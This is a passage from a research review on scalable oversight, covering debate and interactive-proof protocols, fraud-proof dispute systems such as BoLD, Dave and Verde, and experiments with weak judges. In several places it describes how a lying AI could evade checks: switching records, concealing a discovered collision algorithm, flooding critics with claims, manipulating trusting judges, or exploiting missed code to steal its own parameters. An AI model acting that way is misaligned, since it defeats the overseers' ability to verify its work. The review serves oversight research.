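If the judge only samples entries, Alice could wait to hear which ones the judge wants before filling them in correctly. She could also record questions that the program would never have asked. Chen and colleagues prevent this with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads a few entries of a long record and rejects, with high probability, any record that is far from every valid one. If the program fixes all its questions in advance, a Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum-style proof then shows that the sampled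 questions are the ones the program would have asked.

If the questions depend on earlier answers, that second proof would involve human judgement. The judge therefore works backwards through the levels of questions, checking at each level that the sampled questions follow from the level before. Alice could exploit this by keeping several nearly correct records and answering each check from whichever is most convenient. To prevent this, she has to send a checksum, a string calculated from a level's questions and answers, for every level before any checks begin. Two different records that are both close enough to the right one never have the same checksum, so she can't switch between them later.

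Checksums of this kind are long because they have to tell apart all the records with up to $\varepsilon \ell$ errors, where $\ell$ is the number of oracle answers. Their length therefore grows with $\varepsilon \ell$. A shorter method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string and makes it extremely hard to find two texts with the same string (a collision). Alice hashes her entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, which she sends to the judge. To show one entry out of a million later, she sends it with about 20 hashes, and the judge checks that they lead to the same final string. She also proves, with a method that Kilian published in 1992, that she knows a full record that matches the string and supports her conclusion. The judge then samples $2/\varepsilon$ entries, or 200 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

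The judge's choice of what to check has to be unpredictable. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that Alice can't replace the conversation with a certificate that anyone could check later using few oracle questions, even if the computation is robust and however long the certificate is. The theorem assumes that the checking procedure uses no randomness except a shared random string much shorter than the input. Alice could then work out which answers the procedure would look up and falsify other answers.

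### An oracle that is itself a formula

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Alice commits to two polynomials. The first, $G$, gives the program's questions, so that $G(i)$ is question number $i$, and the second, $F$, gives the answers. She proves that the program reaches her conclusion with these answers. The judge then picks a random point $u$ and asks the oracle a single question, to check that

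$$F(u) = O(G(u)).$$

If even one answer is false, $F$ and $O(G)$ are different polynomials, and they agree at only a tiny share of points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and $2^{128}$ possible points, the judge would miss a false answer with probability about 3 in $10^{30}$, provided that Alice can't break her commitments.

Any database can be extended to a polynomial like this, so the oracle could be a stored copy of the web. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the judge trusts has to go through the whole database to compute it. The earlier obstacle still applies when the oracle is human judgement, because nobody can ask a person about a random point. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

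### What the protocols cost

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, the length of each question, and the overhead of stronger cryptography. As before, $n$ is the length of the input, $D$ is the depth, and $\ell$ is the number of oracle answers. The number of levels of questions is $d$. The last column assumes a tolerance of 1%, ten levels where levels matter, and at most a 1 in 128 chance of accepting a false result, so $\sigma$ is 7.

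| Protocol | Limit on the liar's compute | Oracle questions | Judge's computing time | Questions at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | None | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | 700 |
| Robust, questions depend on answers | None | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma d(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | 7,000 |
| Robust, with hashing | Polynomial time | $1/\varepsilon$ per run | $1/\varepsilon + n$ per run | 1,400 |
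| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | $n$ | 1 |

Each run of the hashing protocol takes 200 questions and guarantees only that a false result fails at least half the time, so the judge runs it seven times, for a total of 1,400 questions. The 1,400 is an actual count, while the 700 and 7,000 leave out some factors and would be larger if those were included.

The term $\varepsilon \ell D$ can be large. With a million answers, a tolerance of 1% and a depth of 100, it equals a million, so the judge's computer does at least as many steps as there are answers. This may still be worthwhile if each answer takes a person a minute.

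In every row, an honest Alice has to run the whole computation, and the judge has to know which program she should be running. Chen and colleagues list this second requirement as an open problem, because much of oversight concerns tasks that nobody knows how to write as a program. They also leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the prover

An AI model is software, so a judge who controls the machine it runs on can save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* uses this in place of hashing. Alice fixes her record, and before each question the judge restores her to the state she was in at that point. She doesn't remember the earlier questions, so she can't adapt her answers to them. The judge needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ oracle questions. After reading the circuit once in advance, the judge also needs computing time close to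 the length of the input and output. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation, and the guarantee holds against a liar with unlimited compute.

It fails if Alice can leave herself notes anywhere the judge does not also restore. A judge who reaches the model through another company's servers would have to trust that company to restore it properly.

In a small test of the method, the oracle was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the program took a majority vote of its answers on up to 67 million six-pixel samples of one image. Whatever the number of samples, the judge asked a median of 74 to 80 questions, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. It needed so few because the researchers had selected 50 images with clear majorities, whose results would typically stay the same even if about 30% of the answers were wrong.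 If a result could tolerate only 1% wrong answers, the same formula would give 2,828 questions. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the program alone, though this would matter less if each oracle answer took longer to produce.

### Guarantees that depend on a hard problem

The first two protocols in the table and the rewinding protocol have statistical soundness. A liar with unlimited compute still fails, because the soundness proof relies only on how often a random check would miss an error. The hashing and low-degree protocols have computational soundness, which holds only while some mathematical problem remains too hard for the liar to solve.

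A better algorithm is usually a bigger threat to computational soundness than more hardware. Finding a collision by trial and error in a good hash function with 256-bit outputs takes around $2^{128}$ attempts. A liar who made $10^{20}$ attempts a second would need about 100 billion years, and with a thousand times as much hardware, it would still take about 100 million. A better algorithm for finding collisions could remove this protection at once. A capable AI might discover one, and if that AI were the adversary, it would have no reason to publish it.

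In 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in $n$. In October, OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI, with a proof that the proof checker Lean had verified, and Anthropic published another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* cites the hypothesis's refutation as a reason to doubt that oversight should depend on unproven assumptions. For the same reason, it cites a further result that builds on the refutation and gives a faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem that protects much of today's internet traffic.

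Neither result breaks the protocols of Chen and colleagues. None of these protocols uses elliptic curves, though some proof systems already in use do. The hashing protocol assumes that nobody can find collisions in polynomial time. An attacker can write the search for a collision as a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable for each logic gate in the hash function. The new algorithms take $2^{o(m)}$ steps for $m$ gates, where the exponent grows more slowly than $m$. This can still be far more than any polynomial, and a practical hash function has many thousands of gates, so trial and error may remain the faster attack. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every such hash function. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which is open.

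The low-degree protocol also needs the short integer solution problem to be hard. The task is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, such that multiplying each column of a large matrix by one of them and adding the results gives zero modulo some number. This is a lattice problem, where a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Efficient versions use lattices with extra structure.

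One can write this search as a 3-SAT problem too, so the October algorithms threaten it no more directly than they threaten hashing. An attack might also exploit the extra structure in the efficient versions. A designer could avoid that structure, but the matrices would be larger and the proofs slower.

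## Dispute systems in use, where one honest party can face richer opponents

Checking takes much less computation when the judge has an honest ally, and commercial systems already rely on this for computations that involve no human judgement. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who pays several servers to run the same program. If their answers differ, the client can still determine the correct one as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The same researchers call this model refereed delegation in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011).

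### Finding the disputed step by halving

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a program of 1,048,576 steps, and Alice lies about the result. They agree on the program's starting state, meaning everything in its memory, but not on its final state. Each of them sends the judge a hash of a state instead of the state itself, so the judge can compare gigabytes of memory by looking at two short strings. The search then goes as follows:

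1. The judge asks both for the hash of the state after step 524,288, the midpoint.
2. If the hashes match, the judge keeps the second half of the program. If they differ, the judge keeps the first half.
3. The judge repeats this on the remaining half.

Alice and Bob always agree about the start of the remaining part and disagree about its end. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge runs it to see who is right. A program of a billion steps would take 30 rounds.

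To run that step, the judge needs only the few words of memory that the step uses, rather than the program's whole memory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) hashes the state in pairs, as in the hashing protocol of Chen and colleagues, so a server can send just those words, each with a short chain of hashes.

In the halving version of doubly-efficient debate, the judge had to read entire memory states. Hashing avoids this, but the guarantee then fails if Alice can find collisions. Bob runs the program once, then reruns shorter and shorter parts of it during the search. Together, the reruns take about as long as one more full run.

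### When one attacker opens many disputes

Blockchains use this method with large sums at stake. Every computer that validates the Ethereum blockchain must run all its programs, which makes computing there slow and expensive. Services called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. A result stands unless someone disputes it within about a week, and disputes are settled on Ethereum. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

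*Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) explains that exhaustion attacks complicate designers' original expectation that one honest challenger would be enough to protect a rollup. An attacker posts many false claims under different names and tries to outlast the defenders financially. Each claim would fail if challenged, but the honest side may run out of money or computers before it has challenged them all.

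Handling the disputes one at a time would save resources, but at a week each, 1,000 disputes would take 19 years. Handling them in parallel would require the honest side to fight 1,000 opponents at once.

A knockout tournament would make the liars eliminate one another, but it could also eliminate the correct result, because a dishonest player could post that result and then lose on purpose by lying about a midpoint. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a related weakness in Arbitrum's first dispute system. An attacker with $N$ accounts uses one to post a false result and the others to defend the correct one. The defenders lose to the false account one after another, as slowly as possible, which delays the outcome by roughly $2N$ weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of approved, well-known parties take part.

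### Tournaments and deposits

Nehab and Teixeira fixed the tournament by making every player commit to the whole computation in advance. Each player hashes the state after every step and combines these hashes into one. The judge can then check every midpoint against that commitment, so nobody can post the correct history and misrepresent it later. Anyone can also take over defending a correct history without trusting the person who posted it. With $p$ players, the honest side plays about $\log_2 p$ matches.

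In a test of this system, one honest player faced 300 dishonest ones. The program calculated household electricity bills in about 10 billion instructions. The honest player won after 128 minutes, with all the players sharing one 48-core machine. Making the commitment increased the calculation time from 109 to 250 seconds, even though the players recorded only one state in every 16.8 million at first and filled in the disputed parts later. The opponents cheated in just three scripted ways, so the test shows that the system can handle the load, while the protection against cleverer liars comes from the proof.

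A tournament on a blockchain takes much longer, because an attacker may be able to block the honest side's messages for a while. Designers usually allow for a week of blocking in total, but a tournament that has to allow for it separately in each round takes an extra week per round.

BoLD, which replaced Arbitrum's first system, runs all the disputes at once and finishes within about two weeks, however many false claims there are. By contrast, Alvarez and colleagues estimate that eight false claims could keep a tournament going for five weeks. But the honest side's costs in BoLD grow in proportion to the attacker's, so the protection depends on the size of the deposits.

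Everyone who posts a claim must lock up a deposit, which they lose if the claim is false. BoLD narrows a dispute through three levels of detail, and an attacker who makes $N$ deposits at one level can force the honest side to make $N$ at the next. The deposits therefore shrink from level to level, and Arbitrum recommends 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency). It calculates that an attacker would then have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need.

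At that ratio, defenders need about $155 million to withstand a billion-dollar attack. They can pool their money and get it back if they win, but they must have it when the attack comes. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would protect much poorer defenders, but it would require an opening deposit of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion when Arbitrum did the calculation.

In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) try to keep the low cost of a tournament while shortening the delay. Their protocol puts the claims into small groups and marks a claim each time it misses a deadline. A claim drops out only when it has more marks than blocking could explain. Because the allowance for blocking covers the whole dispute, each round can take less than a day.

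They compare what the honest side would need against an attacker willing to lose 3 million ether:

| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Other costs (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Tournament with one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Nehab and colleagues work on Cartesi, a competitor of Arbitrum. The five weeks for Dave assume that the attacker doesn't block any messages, and with a full week of blocking, their figures give about seven weeks. Still, the comparison shows that a poor defender can hold out against a far richer attacker if everyone is willing to wait longer for the result.

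On Bitcoin, whose programs can do much less, *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes paying for later disputes with the winnings from earlier ones. An honest party starts with a few disputes and takes on about twice as many in each round. If it started with one, it could defeat 1,023 challengers in ten rounds without adding more of its own money.

### Bribes and inattention

A rich attacker can also pay to keep the honest side's moves off the blockchain. Ethereum adds transactions in blocks, and whoever assembles a block chooses what goes into it. Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding game. The defender has a budget $D$ and must get $N$ moves accepted within $T$ blocks. The attacker, with a budget $A$, sees each bid and can match it to keep the move out. The attacker can force a win exactly when

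$$A \ge \frac{T - N + 1}{N}\, D.$$

The defender's best strategy is to bid $D/N$ in every block, where $D$ is its budget and $N$ is the number of moves it needs to make. The attacker can let $N - 1$ moves through but has to match the bid in every other block. If the defender needs 60 moves in a week of 50,400 blocks, the attacker needs about 839 times the defender's budget. A long deadline helps the poorer side because the defender pays only for moves that get through, while the attacker has to pay for almost every block. The basic model assumes that whoever assembles a block takes the higher bid.

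*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that dispute systems depend on at least one honest party who is watching and motivated to open a dispute. Checking costs money and seems like a waste when nobody cheats, but if everyone stops checking, cheating becomes profitable. Arbitrum acknowledges this problem and suggests that future versions could reward validators for showing that they have checked.

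BoLD has been running on Arbitrum's main network since February 2025. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays a dispute from a public test network in which the validators narrowed their disagreement to a single step. The cost ratios for large attacks come from calculations, not actual attacks.

### Checking how a model was trained

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning. A client pays two or more companies to train the same model on the same data, or to run it on the same input. If the results differ, a judge who couldn't train the model can find out who is wrong.

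Training consists of many small updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The companies save the model's state at intervals, and the judge compares hashes of these checkpoints to find the interval where the companies' hashes first differ. The companies then rerun that interval with checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until they have isolated a single update. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each company repeats less than 6% of the training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

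One update is still too much work for the judge to repeat, so the search continues inside it. An update is a network of operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, and both companies send hashes of each operation's inputs and output. The judge finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the companies disagree about its inputs, the judge can settle the dispute by checking the earlier hashes. The judge has to repeat the operation only if they agree on the inputs but not on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

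The search only works if two honest companies get exactly the same numbers, and normally they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 100 million, minus 100 million and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives 0, because minus 99,999,999 rounds to minus 100 million. Graphics processors (GPUs) split sums into parts calculated in parallel, and different models of GPU split them differently, so an honest company could appear to be lying because it used different hardware.

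Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order. When it multiplies two tables, it can calculate many entries of the result at once, but it always adds up the terms of each entry in the same sequence. This makes the results identical across GPUs, but slows them down. The table shows how much longer each task took than with standard software:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
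|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

At least two companies have to run the training, so the total cost for the 1-billion-parameter model is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. A cryptographic proof from a single company would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. Proving one training update for a 125-million-parameter model takes about 15 minutes.

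*Refereed Learning* (2025) cites Verde as a commercial use of one of the protocols from Canetti and colleagues. The version that Arun and colleagues tested was limited to one GPU per company and to 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers to save memory. If all the companies are dishonest, the judge will accept a false result. It could also accept one without any conspiracy if all the companies rent the same faulty data centre.

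### What carries over to AI oversight

These systems support the central claim of doubly-efficient debate, that a liar with more compute gains almost nothing in a single dispute if the honest side can run the program. They also reveal a danger that the debate theorems don't cover, because the theorems deal with one question at a time. An AI could make more claims than an honest critic can check. Deposits deter people who care about losing money, but it is unclear what an AI would have to lose. A developer could instead limit how many claims the AI may make before someone has checked the earlier ones.

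The halving search is harder to transfer because it needs a deterministic program and an exact record of every step. Two honest AIs that review the same studies on caffeine might word their first sentences differently. The search would find that difference immediately, even though neither AI had made a mistake. If everyone fixed the random choices in advance, Verde could establish that a particular model produced a particular review, but not that the review was right, because the judge only checks arithmetic and doesn't decide whether a study is flawed.

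The honest party also needs enough compute to run the full computation. To dispute the result of a large training run in Verde, a company must have done the whole run itself.

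## Experiments in which a weaker judge decides between stronger debaters

A judge must weigh arguments in ordinary language when a dispute isn't about arithmetic, and only experiments can show how well people or language models do that. In a typical experiment, two equally strong debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for opposite answers to a question. The researchers know the correct answer and count how often a weaker judge picks it.

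The judge may be weaker because it lacks information, for example when only the debaters can read a text. It may also lack ability, because it is a smaller model or has no calculator. Only a gap in ability resembles a compute gap, because a less able judge can have all the facts and still be unable to work out the answer.

### Missing information and missing ability

Much of the early work hid information from the judge, often passages from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates between skilled people helped human judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

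*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and ability between debaters and judges, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, everyone had the same text. The ninth set included images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

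The researchers compared debate with two baselines. In direct answering, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because its judge hears only the wrong side in half of all cases. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the task. When only the debaters had the article, most judges did better with a debate than alone because the debate passed on information from the article, but every judge did best by reading the article itself.

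When everyone had the same text, debate had little to pass on, and the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Lower |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most relevant to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all.

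Three-round debates worked no better than one-round debates. In the 2018 theorem, each extra round lets the judge decide harder questions, so these debates probably weren't working the way the theorem describes. Many of the questions may also have been too simple to need several rounds.

Debate looked better when an AI chose for itself which answer to defend. When the AI argued alone, as a consultant, judges mostly believed it even if it had chosen the wrong answer. When a second AI argued against it, judges noticed the mistake much more often, but they also rejected more correct answers. This trade-off is useful for training, because a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

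*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of both the judge and the debaters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The judge's results improved with its general ability, while stronger debaters did no better against it. This suggests that a capable judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters, but only if they are equally matched and actually oppose each other.

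### Judges who have practised

Language models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that this had limited their judges' accuracy. A follow-up experiment in 2024 supports this. Two copies of GPT-4o debated questions on subjects such as chemistry, law and history, one defending the correct answer and the other the most plausible wrong one. The judge saw the same question as the debaters. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges were about 6 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on the same questions without debates. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge with access to the debates never did better than the judge trained without them.

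The trained judge was also more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. But it had been trained only on GPT-4o's debates, so debates between weaker models were less like its training data, which could explain part of the trend.

A badly calibrated judge can distort the baseline too. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) first trained a better-calibrated judge, then trained a Llama model to win debates about QuALITY passages against itself. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a lone consultant to be more persuasive did not significantly raise it.

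*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* trains each judge against the agents it will face, so that it performs about as well as its capacity allows. A fixed judge could make a good protocol look bad just because it never learns those agents' strategies.

### Whether lying pays

High judge accuracy can be a misleading goal. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI chooses to say. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to a school maths problem to defend, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. The trusting judge would be right equally often without overseeing anything, and would still believe the AI if it started to lie.

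They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability the judge gives the correct answer after an AI has argued for it. Let $p_\bot$ be the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The trusting judge's score is zero, because the AI gains nothing by being honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report their results using a version of the score without logarithms, which simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$.

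The test used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The other AIs were stronger models, and some also had a calculator that the judge lacked.

| Protocol | Score | $p_\top - p_\bot$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One AI gives one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

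Debate scored highest, but only slightly above the judge alone. On average, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of about 81% alone and 84 to 86% after a debate. These averages combine AIs with and without the calculator, so they don't measure the calculator's effect.

In consultancy, where the judge questions an AI, the judge believed a liar almost as readily as an honest AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation itself let consultants manipulate the judge. The consultants also had different instructions from the AIs that gave a single argument, which may explain part of the difference.

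An average also hides rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that a single piece of vulnerable code that a judge misses could let an AI steal its own parameters. They suggest that future tests measure a protocol's worst scores.

### Most of the benefit comes from the first objection

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give the judge all the information the debaters have. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both can then add arguments before a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

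The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from grids of coloured squares. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds more than 700 olympiad maths problems.

The table gives each judge's macro-F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share of them that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejecting wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

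| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | First objection only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
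| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight pairings. In one of those five, gpt-oss on maths, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone, so it only undid the harm from letting the proposer defend itself.

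In the pairings that improved, almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals. On the code tasks, Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge a second consultant, which doubled consultancy's compute. Debate still did better, so the judge benefited from an independent check, not just from more text.

A commenter argued that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges in consultancy tend to accept too many solutions. Measured by accuracy instead, the five gains shrink to between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points, but all remain statistically significant.

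A programming example from the first version of the post shows how an objection can help. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program rejected an input only if $s$ was below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the case $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, where the smallest possible total is 5, the judge traced that case too and rejected the program.

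In another example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

From these cases and others, Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. For gpt-oss-20B on code, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. For the judges that improved, that share stayed around 90% or higher in debate. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were so few pairings.

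Even judges that improved often seemed to copy the critic. Qwen3.5-35B classified 88% of solutions correctly when the critic was right but only 47% when the critic was wrong, although the solutions the critic got wrong were probably harder too. Elasky and colleagues suspect that many judges were "likely just rubber stamping".

That would be fine with an honest critic, but a dishonest one could exploit it. The critic in these experiments had no reason to lie, and a commenter said the method sounded more like a grader with extra help than like adversarial debate. The experiments show that an honest critic's first objection can help a weak judge, but not that the judge could tell an honest critic from a dishonest one.

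*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the stronger AIs resolve their disagreements step by step instead of debating. In one pairing, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to check than a debate. But the method relies on honesty even more than debate does, because two AIs that both want to deceive the judge could agree on a false answer.

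### When checking a fact makes the verdict worse

A 2026 experiment gave AI judges an oracle to question, as in the theory, and found that the oracle could do harm. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, such as whether a trade blockade had helped or hurt one side's economy. The debaters could read a page describing each continent. The judge could only ask the oracle, another model, whether the page supported a particular statement.

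The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Letting the larger judge ask an oracle a single question more than quadrupled the liar's chance of winning. Most of the judge's new mistakes came from wrong answers by the oracle. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the oracle answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

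The smaller judge usually failed in a different way. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then concluded that the rest of the argument was also sound.

A better oracle might remove the first problem. The second is harder to fix because it depends on which question the judge asks. In doubly-efficient debate, the rules make the disputed step the question, and the answer settles the debate. In this experiment, the judge had to choose a question and decide what the answer implied. Twenty questions may have been enough to avoid both problems, but only 39 debates tested this, too few to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 5%.

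### People compared with models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, had people and models judge debates drawn from the same set of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges answered before and after the debate.

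In the main human group, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Coin flips would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is very unlikely to come from guessing. The gains in the three groups were 16, 11 and 4 points.

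The 80 people who questioned a lone consultant became more confident but no more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after). They ended up less accurate than the debate groups, but the consultancy group is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Judges were correct somewhat more often when they were confident. In the two groups that didn't include AI discussion partners, 61% of all judgements after the debate were correct. The 28% of judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

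AI judges without any assigned belief started from a very different position:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The title's contrast between people who correct themselves and models that don't refers to the change in accuracy. All the larger models, including any that the debate had made less accurate, ended up far more accurate than people. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, which would have left them little to learn from the debate.

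Carro and colleagues created misinformed AI judges by instructing models to hold false beliefs. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike a person with a false belief, the judges had been told both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the results may therefore partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

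When groups of people voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly, and seven copies were no better than three. A majority vote adds little when copies of one model make the same mistakes, just as it adds little among people who share a bias. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority often gave way even when they were right.

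### Training debaters against a weak judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters were only prompted to debate, not trained to do it. The debate proposal involves training them, which gives them many chances to learn what fools the judge.

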